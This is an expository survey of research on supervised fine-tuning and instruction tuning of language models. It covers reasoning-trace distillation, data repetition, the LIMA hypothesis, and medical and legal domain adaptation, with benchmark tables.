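After 20 training steps, the model had learned to write at length but not to use the extra text well. On one geometry problem, the version from step 40 repeatedly wrote that it was stuck, but it didn't switch to a simpler method and ran out of tokens. The version from step 640 also made an arithmetic error, but it found the mistake by solving the problem another way and comparing the results.

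After one pass through the data, the model was only slightly better at science and programming than before, and it was worse at following instructions. Some earlier studies stopped at about this point, so they may have underestimated how much supervised fine-tuning transfers. Chu and colleagues trained without long traces, which may instead explain their negative result.

Repetition also mattered more than the number of problems. In two runs of 640 steps with the same batch size, one model trained on about 2,500 problems eight times and another on about 20,000 problems once. The first scored 59.9% in science and the second 46.8%. Training on all 20,000 problems eight times gave 63.3%, so more problems still helped, although this run processed eight times as many examples.

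Too much training eventually lowered scores broadly, even in mathematics, and made answers longer again. This happened with 16 passes over the data and a high learning rate that never decreased.

Ren and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, with the same number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning scored 63.3% in science, compared with 51.2% for the better of two versions of reinforcement learning. This does not show that supervised fine-tuning is better in general, because the supervised model could copy a larger model's traces and the comparison did not match total computation.

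### Model size and side effects

Small models benefited much less. After the same training on long traces, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500, from 14.3% to 9.4% in science and from 9.1% to 7.0% in programming, but its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

The science score is below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because many answers never reached a conclusion. The answers averaged about 28,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. In one mathematics problem, the small model found the right candidates early. It then copied the wording of a check, writing dozens of times that it would check them, but ran out of space without doing so.

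Ren and colleagues compared the two models' predictions on 11 long training traces to see what the small model had failed to learn. The 14-billion-parameter model gave 89% of the tokens a higher probability than the small model did. Its largest advantages were often on words such as "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check", which mark a decision about what to do next. Its advantage was smaller on routine calculation.

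A model also needs suitable pretraining. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes models that failed at programming after fine-tuning on mathematics, and others that failed at mathematics after fine-tuning on programming. Some of them had no language pretraining but could still write coherent solutions in the subject they were trained on, so coherent reasoning in one subject does not prove a general ability.

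Long traces had drawbacks for larger models too. Qwen models followed instructions less accurately after training on long traces than after training on short solutions, scoring 68.9% against 71.7% on IFEval at 14 billion parameters and 56.6% against 63.7% at 8 billion. Both still improved on their starting scores, but Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2% to 42.3%, while its science score rose from 31.6% to 50.2%. Long traces also weakened refusals of harmful requests more than short solutions did.

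### A few good question sources or many

The Countdown result suggests that varied questions matter less when the answers contain useful procedures. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of questions in a large set of experiments on reasoning data. For each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples they had made and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

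One study compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions. Using questions from only the best one or two sources gave better results than using the best eight or 16, which suggests that adding more sources does not always help.

The finding is about sources, though, and one source can contain many kinds of question. Because the number of examples was fixed, each added source also replaced questions from a better one. Training on the best mathematics source gave an average of 58.8 on the mathematics benchmarks, while training on another gave only 38.6. The experiment shows that extra variety may not be worth a loss of quality, but not what variety does when quality stays the same. The benchmarks also covered the same three fields as the training data, so they could not measure a benefit in other fields.

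*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also found that long mathematics and programming traces gave the best results when they came from the top one or two sources. This finding is only partly independent because the paper used the quality ranking from OpenThoughts. *HoneyBee* (2025) similarly found that, for reasoning about images and text, a mixture of sources did no better than the best single dataset.

Including several answers to the same question can also add variety. Guha and colleagues found that sampling 16 answers per question was an effective way to enlarge a dataset. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which also concerns images and text, going from one answer per question to eight raised the average score from 50.5 to 55.2. The researchers credit the variety of answers, but the larger number of examples may also have helped.

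Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none gave a significant improvement. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that poor human solutions were harmful. One possible explanation is that a long trace with a wrong final answer can still contain useful steps, whereas a short solution with missing steps offers little to learn from.

Topic may be the wrong measure of variety in this kind of data. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training on problems that share the test problems' topic with training on problems that share their solution method. Training on the same method gave better results in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points in one set of experiments and 14.3 in another. The same-topic problems were more similar to the test problems in both wording and embeddings,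 so a measure of variety based on embeddings could miss the differences that matter most for reasoning. All the experiments used mathematics problems, so they don't show whether a shared method also matters more than a shared subject.

### Which traces transfer

A model can learn more from one correct trace than from another for the same problem. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces for about 500,000 mathematics problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained four base models on each set. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

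| Base model | Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | Traces from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The gpt-oss traces gave better results than the DeepSeek traces in every case, even though their training loss was much higher, at about 0.6 compared with 0.2 to 0.3. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in loss to the DeepSeek traces' larger share of routine tokens, such as those in simple calculations, which are easy to predict and lower the average. The losses were fairly close on tokens that mark a turn in the reasoning. A low loss therefore does not show that a set of traces is good training data.

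The researchers then had another model label each step. In the DeepSeek traces, 33% of steps proposed a new approach, compared with 23% in the gpt-oss traces. A proposal in the DeepSeek traces was also more likely to be followed immediately by another (a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.34). The trained models learned the same pattern, and much of their output consisted of ideas that they never developed.

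To test whether this habit caused the difference, Li and colleagues ranked the DeepSeek traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "another". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest such steps raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest 20% of traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so length was not the problem. The filtering closed 2.2 points of the 5.3-point gap between the two sources, leaving more than half of it unexplained.

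These results are consistent with the benefit of backtracking in Countdown. It helps to try another approach after one fails, but not to jump between ideas without working any of them out. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on traces from DeepSeek-R1 also led to broad gains, so models can still learn something that transfers from less efficient traces.

Developers may not need to train models on whole reasoning traces. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, cut the middle out of long traces, which removed about 20% of all tokens, and trained models on the rest. After this training on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 67.5% on three mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 65.8% after training on full traces. Keeping only the beginning gave 62.2%, and keeping only the end gave 59.9%.

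The small advantage of removing the middle over keeping full traces could be noise. One of the three benchmarks has only 30 questions, and the difference there was about two percentage points, or less than one question. There is stronger evidence that removing the middle did no clear harm. When the researchers measured how much a model relied on each part of a trace while writing its answer, the middle again mattered least. It often contained repeated checks and detours.

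The most capable model does not always supply the best traces for training. Guha and colleagues got better results with traces from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on the benchmarks. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies a related method, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model guides the training. Training on programming or science questions generally improved the student's mathematics, but changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject of the questions. Some apparent transfer between subjects may therefore come more from the teacher's abilities than from a procedure that the questions require.

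Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, propose a theory of what models don't learn from supervised traces. They treat a trace as a combination of skills, such as substituting a value, and routing, the choice of which earlier result to use next. If the data contain only one standard solution to each problem, a skill always appears in its usual setting, and the model can reproduce the whole sequence without learning that the skill also works elsewhere.

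They measure the difference between the full range of valid solutions and the solutions in the data as

gap = 2 × the average of (1 − s)

For each problem, s is the share of its valid solutions that the data include, weighted by how likely each solution is. If a problem has four equally likely solutions and the data include one, s is 0.25 and the gap for that problem is 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. Including a second solution reduces the gap to 1. This may be one reason it is useful for the data to include several answers to the same question.

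Reinforcement learning can teach a model some of the missing solutions if the model sometimes writes them and they succeed more often than the alternatives. Kong and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks in which a model applies a series of changes to a string. Models did best on new combinations of operations when they first trained on supervised traces covering every basic operation, then used reinforcement learning to practise combinations absent from those traces. These tasks are much simpler than most real problems, but the result supports using the two methods for different purposes.

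### Beyond mathematics and code

Most of these tests have definite answers that a program can check. Even the science questions in GPQA-Diamond are multiple choice. The results are therefore weaker evidence about tasks such as judging an argument, where more than one reading may be reasonable.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tested models on scientific argument, using research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, identified 96% of claims correctly by the paper's measure. But it was right only 49.5% of the time when deciding whether an author's reply agreed with a reviewer, disputed the point or did neither. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.5%, about the same as guessing. Both models are now old, so these scores do not show what current models can do.

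The researchers then trained small Llama models on 3,000 examples with two to four sentences of reasoning, and afterwards with reinforcement learning. As in the CoT Collection, the model that wrote the reasoning was given the correct answer first. The trained 3-billion-parameter model did better than o3 at judging replies. Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest gains in two tasks about evidence, while reinforcement learning brought most of the improvement in finding claims.

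The comparison with o3 is uneven, because o3 had no examples of the task and the small model had trained on it. The categories also have specific definitions, so that a polite remark, for instance, is grouped with replies that make no argument, even if it sounds like agreement. Some of the improvement may come from learning these definitions, much as Kung and Peng's models gained from learning the permitted labels. Training a version on the same examples without the reasoning would help to separate this effect from the effect of the reasoning.

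## What one instruction-tuned model saves

A developer who needs to translate letters, summarise reports and sort film reviews could fine-tune a separate model for each job. An instruction-tuned model can do all three with the same weights. It is versatile enough to do many other tasks too, including some that the developer did not plan for.

A general model is usually less accurate on a task than a model trained for it. Tk-Instruct, for example, scored below a model trained on the test tasks. But when Longpre and colleagues compared Flan-T5, their instruction-tuned model, with a plain T5 fine-tuned on one task at a time, Flan-T5 sometimes did better without any further training, usually on tasks with few training examples. Flan-T5 had an advantage on some of the tasks because they were already in the Flan Collection.

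Instruction tuning can reduce the number of examples and the amount of computation needed to train a model. For whoever runs the model, it can also reduce the model size needed for a given score and the length of prompts, and these savings recur with every request.

### Computation, model size and prompts

Tuning FLAN took about 60 hours on 128 cores of TPUv3, a Google chip for machine learning. Wei and colleagues ran 30,000 training steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. The pretraining corpus had 2.49 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many. If each token takes the same compute in both stages, tuning added about 0.01% to the compute for one pass through that corpus. The tuning figures are for one model, and Wei and colleagues tuned several to get the published FLAN scores.

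Instruction tuning can also make later training cheaper. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on each of five tasks that were not in the Flan Collection. Flan-T5 learned every task in fewer steps and reached higher accuracy. Instruction tuning costs more than fine-tuning on one task, but developers do it once and can reuse the result for every new task. The advantage may be smaller now because developers include instruction data when training some base models, such as Olmo 3.

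The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 beat the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML on MMLU, and its lead widened to 52.4 against 47.1 when the prompt included solved examples. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model should need about a fiftieth as much. But both models were instruction tuned, so this comparison shows the value of a better method or base model, not of tuning itself. Tk-Instruct's lead over the untuned GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters, is more relevant, although Tk-Instruct had trained on prompts laid out like those in the test. The Super-NaturalInstructions experiments also showed that training on more tasks can make up for a smaller model.

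Prompts become shorter when a model no longer needs solved examples. On sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and turning structured data into text, FLAN without solved examples generally matched or beat its base model with them. Leaving out five solved examples of 200 tokens each would save 1,000 tokens per request. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, so the computation saved would equal that used to tune FLAN after about 740,000 requests. It would take more requests if the software stored the processed examples and reused them.

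Solved examples can still be worth their cost after tuning. On BIG-Bench Hard, Flan-T5 scored 26.2 without them and 39.3 with them.

### LIMA and the claim that tuning is superficial

The reduction in examples is the most disputed of these savings. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers. They proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use when it answers people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough.

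Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts with answers in a uniform style. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a creative-writing forum on Reddit and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from 2023. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, Google's Bard's in 58%, and in 65% that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The test may have slightly favoured LIMA, because members of the team wrote 230 of the prompts and had been in contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts.

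In experiments, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 1 to 6. The model scored higher after training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions than after training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it further.

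LIMA was first trained without any conversations, and it stopped following the request in six of ten test chats. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and trained it again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the model conversation from nothing, so this is good evidence that it already had much of the ability.

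The hypothesis combines claims about three different things that tuning might change:

- style, such as the tone, length and layout of an answer
- access to an existing skill, which the model has but seldom uses when someone simply asks
- a new skill, which no prompt could have drawn out of the base model

People's preferences reflect style and access, because readers can see whether an answer is clear and addresses the request. They measure skill less well, because readers may not notice that a confident answer is wrong.

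### Instruction following from other kinds of training

The best evidence for access comes from models that learned to follow instructions from training not designed to teach it. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports how often such models beat an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model, trained on LIMA's prompts and answers, with a language model as the judge. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

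| Further training | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without the prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training a model only on answers doesn't show it which answer belongs to which instruction, so it must have learned the connection earlier. To check this, the researchers tested models with an instruction and two answers, one written for a different instruction. Llama 2 gave the right answer a higher probability in 80.4% of cases before tuning and 77.4% after. The base model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave even higher probabilities to text that was not an answer, such as another question. Training on answers makes answers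 in general more likely, and the model's existing ranking then favours the right one.

The researchers also got a base model to follow instructions without any further training. They wrote three rules that gradually raise the probability of ending the text, lower the probability of repeated tokens, and change the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons.

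Hidden instruction data in pretraining could explain some of this for Llama 2, but it is a less likely explanation for OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include any. The models in the table still lost most of their comparisons to 7-billion-parameter models tuned on about 1,000 examples. The results show that basic instruction following takes very little training, but not that the answers to hard questions were correct.

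### Tasks where more examples kept helping

To measure skill more directly, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with definite answers. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy followed a power law:

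P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is accuracy, D is the number of training examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15, raising it from 40% to 46%, for example. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it held up to the largest datasets tested, which had 2,700 to 15,000 examples.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts for style. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training data grew to the full set of 7,500 mathematics problems.

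A model used as a judge can strongly prefer less accurate answers. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems, while the other solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the more accurate copy's only 0.24% of the time. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model. LIMA's good results with judges are therefore weak evidence of mathematical ability.

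These experiments trained and tested on the same kind of task, so they do not show that more data helps with unseen tasks. They also cannot show whether the error rate fell because the model learned a new skill or because it got better access to one it already had, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. One way to find out would be to let the base model attempt each problem many times. If it sometimes succeeded, it had at least part of the skill before tuning.

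### Small sets of reasoning examples

In early 2025, two teams applied LIMA's idea to mathematical reasoning, where judges' taste matters less. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model and selected 1,000 that were difficult, well formatted and spread over 50 subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set, called s1K, which the table compares with other training data.

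| Further training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| s1K, 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Training on the 1,000 questions in s1K took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for the full set of 59,000, and the scores were about the same. The 3.3-point difference on AIME 2024 is a single question, since the test has only 30. The comparison is fairly clean because the small set is part of the large one. The method saved computation only in the final training run, because the team had to generate traces for all 59,000 questions and have two models attempt them before it could choose the best 1,000.

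Examples spread evenly over subjects did no better on AIME than randomly chosen ones, so a variety of subjects was not enough by itself. The last row shows that supervised fine-tuning could do better than it did with 1,000 examples. That row also has a different teacher model, so the number of examples may not explain the whole difference.

Ye, Huang and colleagues trained the same starting model on only 817 examples in *LIMO* (2025). Its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its MATH500 score from 79.4% to 94.8%. (The starting AIME score is lower than in the table because the two teams tested differently. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per question.) On ten benchmarks, the model averaged 72.8%, compared with 58.3% after training on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts and 32.3% after training on 100,000 from NuminaMath.

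The sets also differed in question difficulty and solution quality, so this does not show that a smaller set is better in itself. Ye and colleagues found that both mattered. On the same 500 problems, training with the best solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training with the worst. Replacing easy problems with past AIME problems raised the score by 16 points, though it also made the training more like the test.

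Much like Zhou and colleagues, they explain their results by arguing that pretraining supplies the mathematics and a few examples show the model how to use it at length. To test this, they trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. The newer model was pretrained on better mathematical data, which fits the explanation, but it may also have had better instruction tuning.

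Both teams used their 1,000 or so examples to further train models that were already instruction tuned, so the results do not show that such a small set could replace the earlier tuning.

There is also some evidence that models can supply reasoning steps themselves. Hwang and colleagues found that removing the middle of each reasoning trace did no clear harm on an updated version of s1K either. When they replaced the middle with text from a model that had only been pretrained, the original answer remained about as likely.

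### Repeating the same examples

How much training a model receives depends on how often examples are repeated as well as how many distinct examples there are. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 passes through its data but chose versions from between the fifth and tenth passes. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested repetition directly by giving each model 51,200 training updates, one example at a time, and varying only the number of distinct examples. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, averaged over GPQA and two years of AIME.

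| Passes | Distinct examples | Test accuracy | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% |

Accuracy more than doubled as the number of distinct examples fell, then levelled off once the model had memorised its training answers. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the set-up did not favour repetition. But too many passes can lower accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

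Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. It completed only 24% of them after one pass, but about 89% after 32. On GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, the one-pass model scored 11.5%, because unfinished answers count as wrong. About 72% of the one-pass model's completed answers were right, compared with 44% for the 32-pass model. The questions the one-pass model finished were probably easier, but there is no sign in these figures that repetition made completed answers more reliable.

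Loss on new examples rose as test accuracy improved, which normally indicates overfitting. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same pattern in LIMA. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition draws out abilities the model already has, but say the cause is still unknown. Training on traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the model was learning how to work through problems more than mathematical content. Nearly half of the traces in s1K had wrong answers too.

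Repetition reduces the number of examples needed but not the computation, since every run had the same number of updates. Ren and colleagues found that new examples can still help alongside repetition. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of more data depended on the model that wrote it. They compared the best results at each training budget by the share of questions solved in at least one of several attempts. Quadrupling the budget raised that share from 55.0% to 66.6% with traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but lowered it from 54.0% to 49.5% with traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher.

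### Whether 1,000 examples contradict "more tasks help"

The two findings are about different things, the number of examples and the number of tasks. LIMA's 1,000 examples range from cooking to programming, and hardly any two involve the same request, so a small set can contain many tasks. When Zhou and colleagues increased the number of examples, they drew them from a single source, and the model did not improve. This fits the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, in which scores levelled off at 64 examples per task but kept rising with the number of tasks. Zhou and colleagues also got better results from varied Stack Exchange examples than from more uniform wikiHow ones.

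Raghavendra and colleagues found that thousands of examples of one task kept improving a model's performance on that same task. This doesn't contradict the levelling-off at 64, which concerned unseen tasks. A developer who wants a good mathematics model has reason to collect many mathematics problems, while one who wants a general assistant will probably gain more from new kinds of request.

The evidence still conflicts on how much variety is enough. LIMA did well with judges after training on 1,000 examples, but Flan-T5's MMLU scores were still rising at more than 1,800 tasks. The difference may come from the base models, since LIMA was about six times as large as the biggest T5, or from the tests, since MMLU measures correct answers and LIMA's judges measured preference. No experiment here varies the number of tasks while measuring style and skill separately on a recent base model.

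New skills are the hardest case to study because researchers rarely know everything in a model's pretraining data. The string-rewriting networks avoid this problem because they had no pretraining. They used a million examples to learn one simple operation, far more than LIMA needed to hold a conversation. Facts missing from pretraining raise a similar difficulty, which matters most in specialised fields such as medicine.

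## Fitting a model to a field such as medicine or law

Domain fitting is instruction tuning with tasks and answers from one field. The training otherwise works as it does for a general model. A hospital, for example, might train a model on doctors' notes paired with discharge letters, so that it learns to turn new notes into letters in the hospital's own format.

The hospital could use three other methods, either instead of domain fitting or alongside it. It could describe the format in the prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples. It could use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for each request and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Or it could continue pretraining, by training the model to predict the next token in a large body of medical text, without instructions or answers.

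The methods differ in what they can change. In the table, "judgement" means decisions such as which of a patient's problems to mention first in the letter.

| Method | Facts | Vocabulary | Answer format | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Only those in the prompt | Can define a few terms | Good control | Can state rules and show a few cases |
| Retrieval | Can supply new facts and update them without training | Supplies the terms in the passages | Little effect | Can supply rules, but the model must apply them |
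| Continued pretraining | Adds some, slowly | Strong effect | Little benefit, and may weaken instruction following | Indirect effect, through the texts |
| Domain fitting | Adds few reliably | Follows the training answers | Strong effect | Can show how experts decide similar cases |

Retrieval can make a specialised model unnecessary. *MedMeta* (2026) compares Google's general model Gemma with its medical version, MedGemma, at writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. When the models were given documents, neither experts nor model judges found a significant difference. When the models had no documents, the model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher. Medical training seems to have mainly improved the model's recall of facts, which matters less when those facts are already in the prompt.

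Fine-tuning can improve a model when adding examples to the prompt does not. *LAMUS* (2026) studies the labelling of parts of legal arguments in US court decisions. Adding a fixed set of solved examples to the prompt did not help general models and could make them worse. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised accuracy to 85.3%, 23.3 points above the baseline.

### A medical case: German medicine

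Data-protection rules often prevent hospitals from sending patient records to an outside company, so they need models small enough to run on their own computers. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, tried to make such models better at German medicine. They used continued pretraining on models that had already been through instruction tuning, so their study shows what a field's texts can do without new instruction data:

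1. They took about 260,000 German web documents and had a language model label each one as medical or not. Three people checked a sample of 100.
2. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to pick 7.3 million medical documents out of 428 million. The texts came from ordinary web pages, including blogs, forums and news sites.
3. They continued pretraining three models on the medical documents for two passes, apparently updating all the weights.
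4. They merged each resulting model with its original version, by setting every weight to a value between the two. This was meant to restore instruction following, which training on plain documents can weaken.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of German multiple-choice questions about medicine.

| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
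| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

The smaller models gained more than six points, but both scored below the original 24-billion-parameter model. The gap was largest on medical exam questions, where the adapted Qwen model scored 54.2% and the original larger model 68.8%. On anatomy and clinical knowledge, the two scored within about three points of each other. The largest model's gain is less certain, because each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

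A model judge also compared written answers. Adaptation made the Qwen model's win rate against the 24-billion-parameter model about 3.5 times as high, although the starting rate may have been low. The adapted models sometimes mixed languages and wrote longer answers.

A second study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), followed eight Qwen models through the same kind of training and tested each at 18 points. A model judge's preference for their answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. With only six models to compare, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but other measurements are consistent with it. Scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while scores for factual accuracy kept rising until the end.

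A model may therefore sound like a doctor before it has learned much medicine. When the researchers scored health conversations using criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models finished above their starting scores. This result is more worrying than the preference scores, though the test had just 180 conversations and most were machine translations.

### Medical models against general models

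A fair test of specialisation compares a medical model with the general model it came from. Older studies often gave the medical model an advantage. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that choosing a prompt to suit the medical model and then using it for both can overstate the benefit. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that most medical language models did not consistently beat their base models once researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately and allowed for chance.

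Newer medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and compared them by average win rate, or how often each model beat the others. The table gives results for the 19 benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

| Medical model | Win rate | General model it came from | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
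| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |

Baichuan-M2's advantage comes partly from reasoning, because it writes out its working and the model it came from does not. A newer general model of similar size, Qwen3 30B, scored slightly higher (0.559). Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its own starting model here but clearly above it on open-ended tasks, 0.568 to 0.516. Models graded those tasks, so some of that lead may come from style. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for another medical model, AntAngelMed, one showing a gain of 0.035 and the other a gain of 0.002.

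The best general models still came first overall. Gemini 3 Pro led on the checkable benchmarks with 0.663, and GPT-5.2 led on the open-ended benchmarks. A developer who can use any model may therefore gain more by choosing a stronger general model than by specialising a weaker one. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result among small models. Medical training improved two models by about 17% and 20% relative to their starting scores, but Qwen3-8B, with no medical tuning, had the highest average.

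Specialisation may also help less as models grow. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma beat Gemma in most medical specialties. At 27 billion parameters, MedGemma had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. Developers trained these medical models in different ways, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of instruction tuning.

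### A legal case: labelling court decisions

Legal scholars who study how courts behave need to label thousands of decisions. For each one, they may record who won, what the case was about and whether the court overruled an earlier decision. In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this labeling.

The existing case labels in two databases of decisions by the US Supreme Court and federal appeals courts were turned into 260 multiple-choice tasks. Each task combined the court's opinion with a written description based on the database's own definitions. The test set was 20% of the 24,916 cases, so the model was tested on new cases using the same tasks it had been trained on.

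They then fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on all 260 tasks together, for three passes through 1.96 billion tokens. The largest, Lawma 8B, began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 40% |
| Mixtral, a general model | 43% |
| SaulLM 54B, a legal model made from Mixtral | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59% |
| Lawma, 135 million parameters | 77% |
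| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% |
| Lawma, 8 billion parameters | 87% |

Training on these tasks raised the Llama model's accuracy by 28 points and put it 9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so the size of that lead is weak evidence about current models. General training on legal text helped much less than training on the tasks themselves. SaulLM, which had both continued pretraining and instruction tuning on legal text, scored only four points higher than Mixtral and did worse than the much smaller Llama model.

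Some of what Lawma learned was probably the databases' conventions. In one task, the model must classify a lower court's decision as liberal or conservative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than always choosing the most common label, and Lawma scored 30 points higher. A careful lawyer who had never seen the database might also disagree with its labels. A model that has learned these conventions is still useful to scholars, because they want labels that follow the same rules throughout.

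A scholar may not need many examples to train a model for a new task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained separate Llama models on ten tasks and found that a few hundred examples were usually enough to match or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seven of them. A single model trained on all 260 tasks was nearly as accurate as models trained separately for each task.

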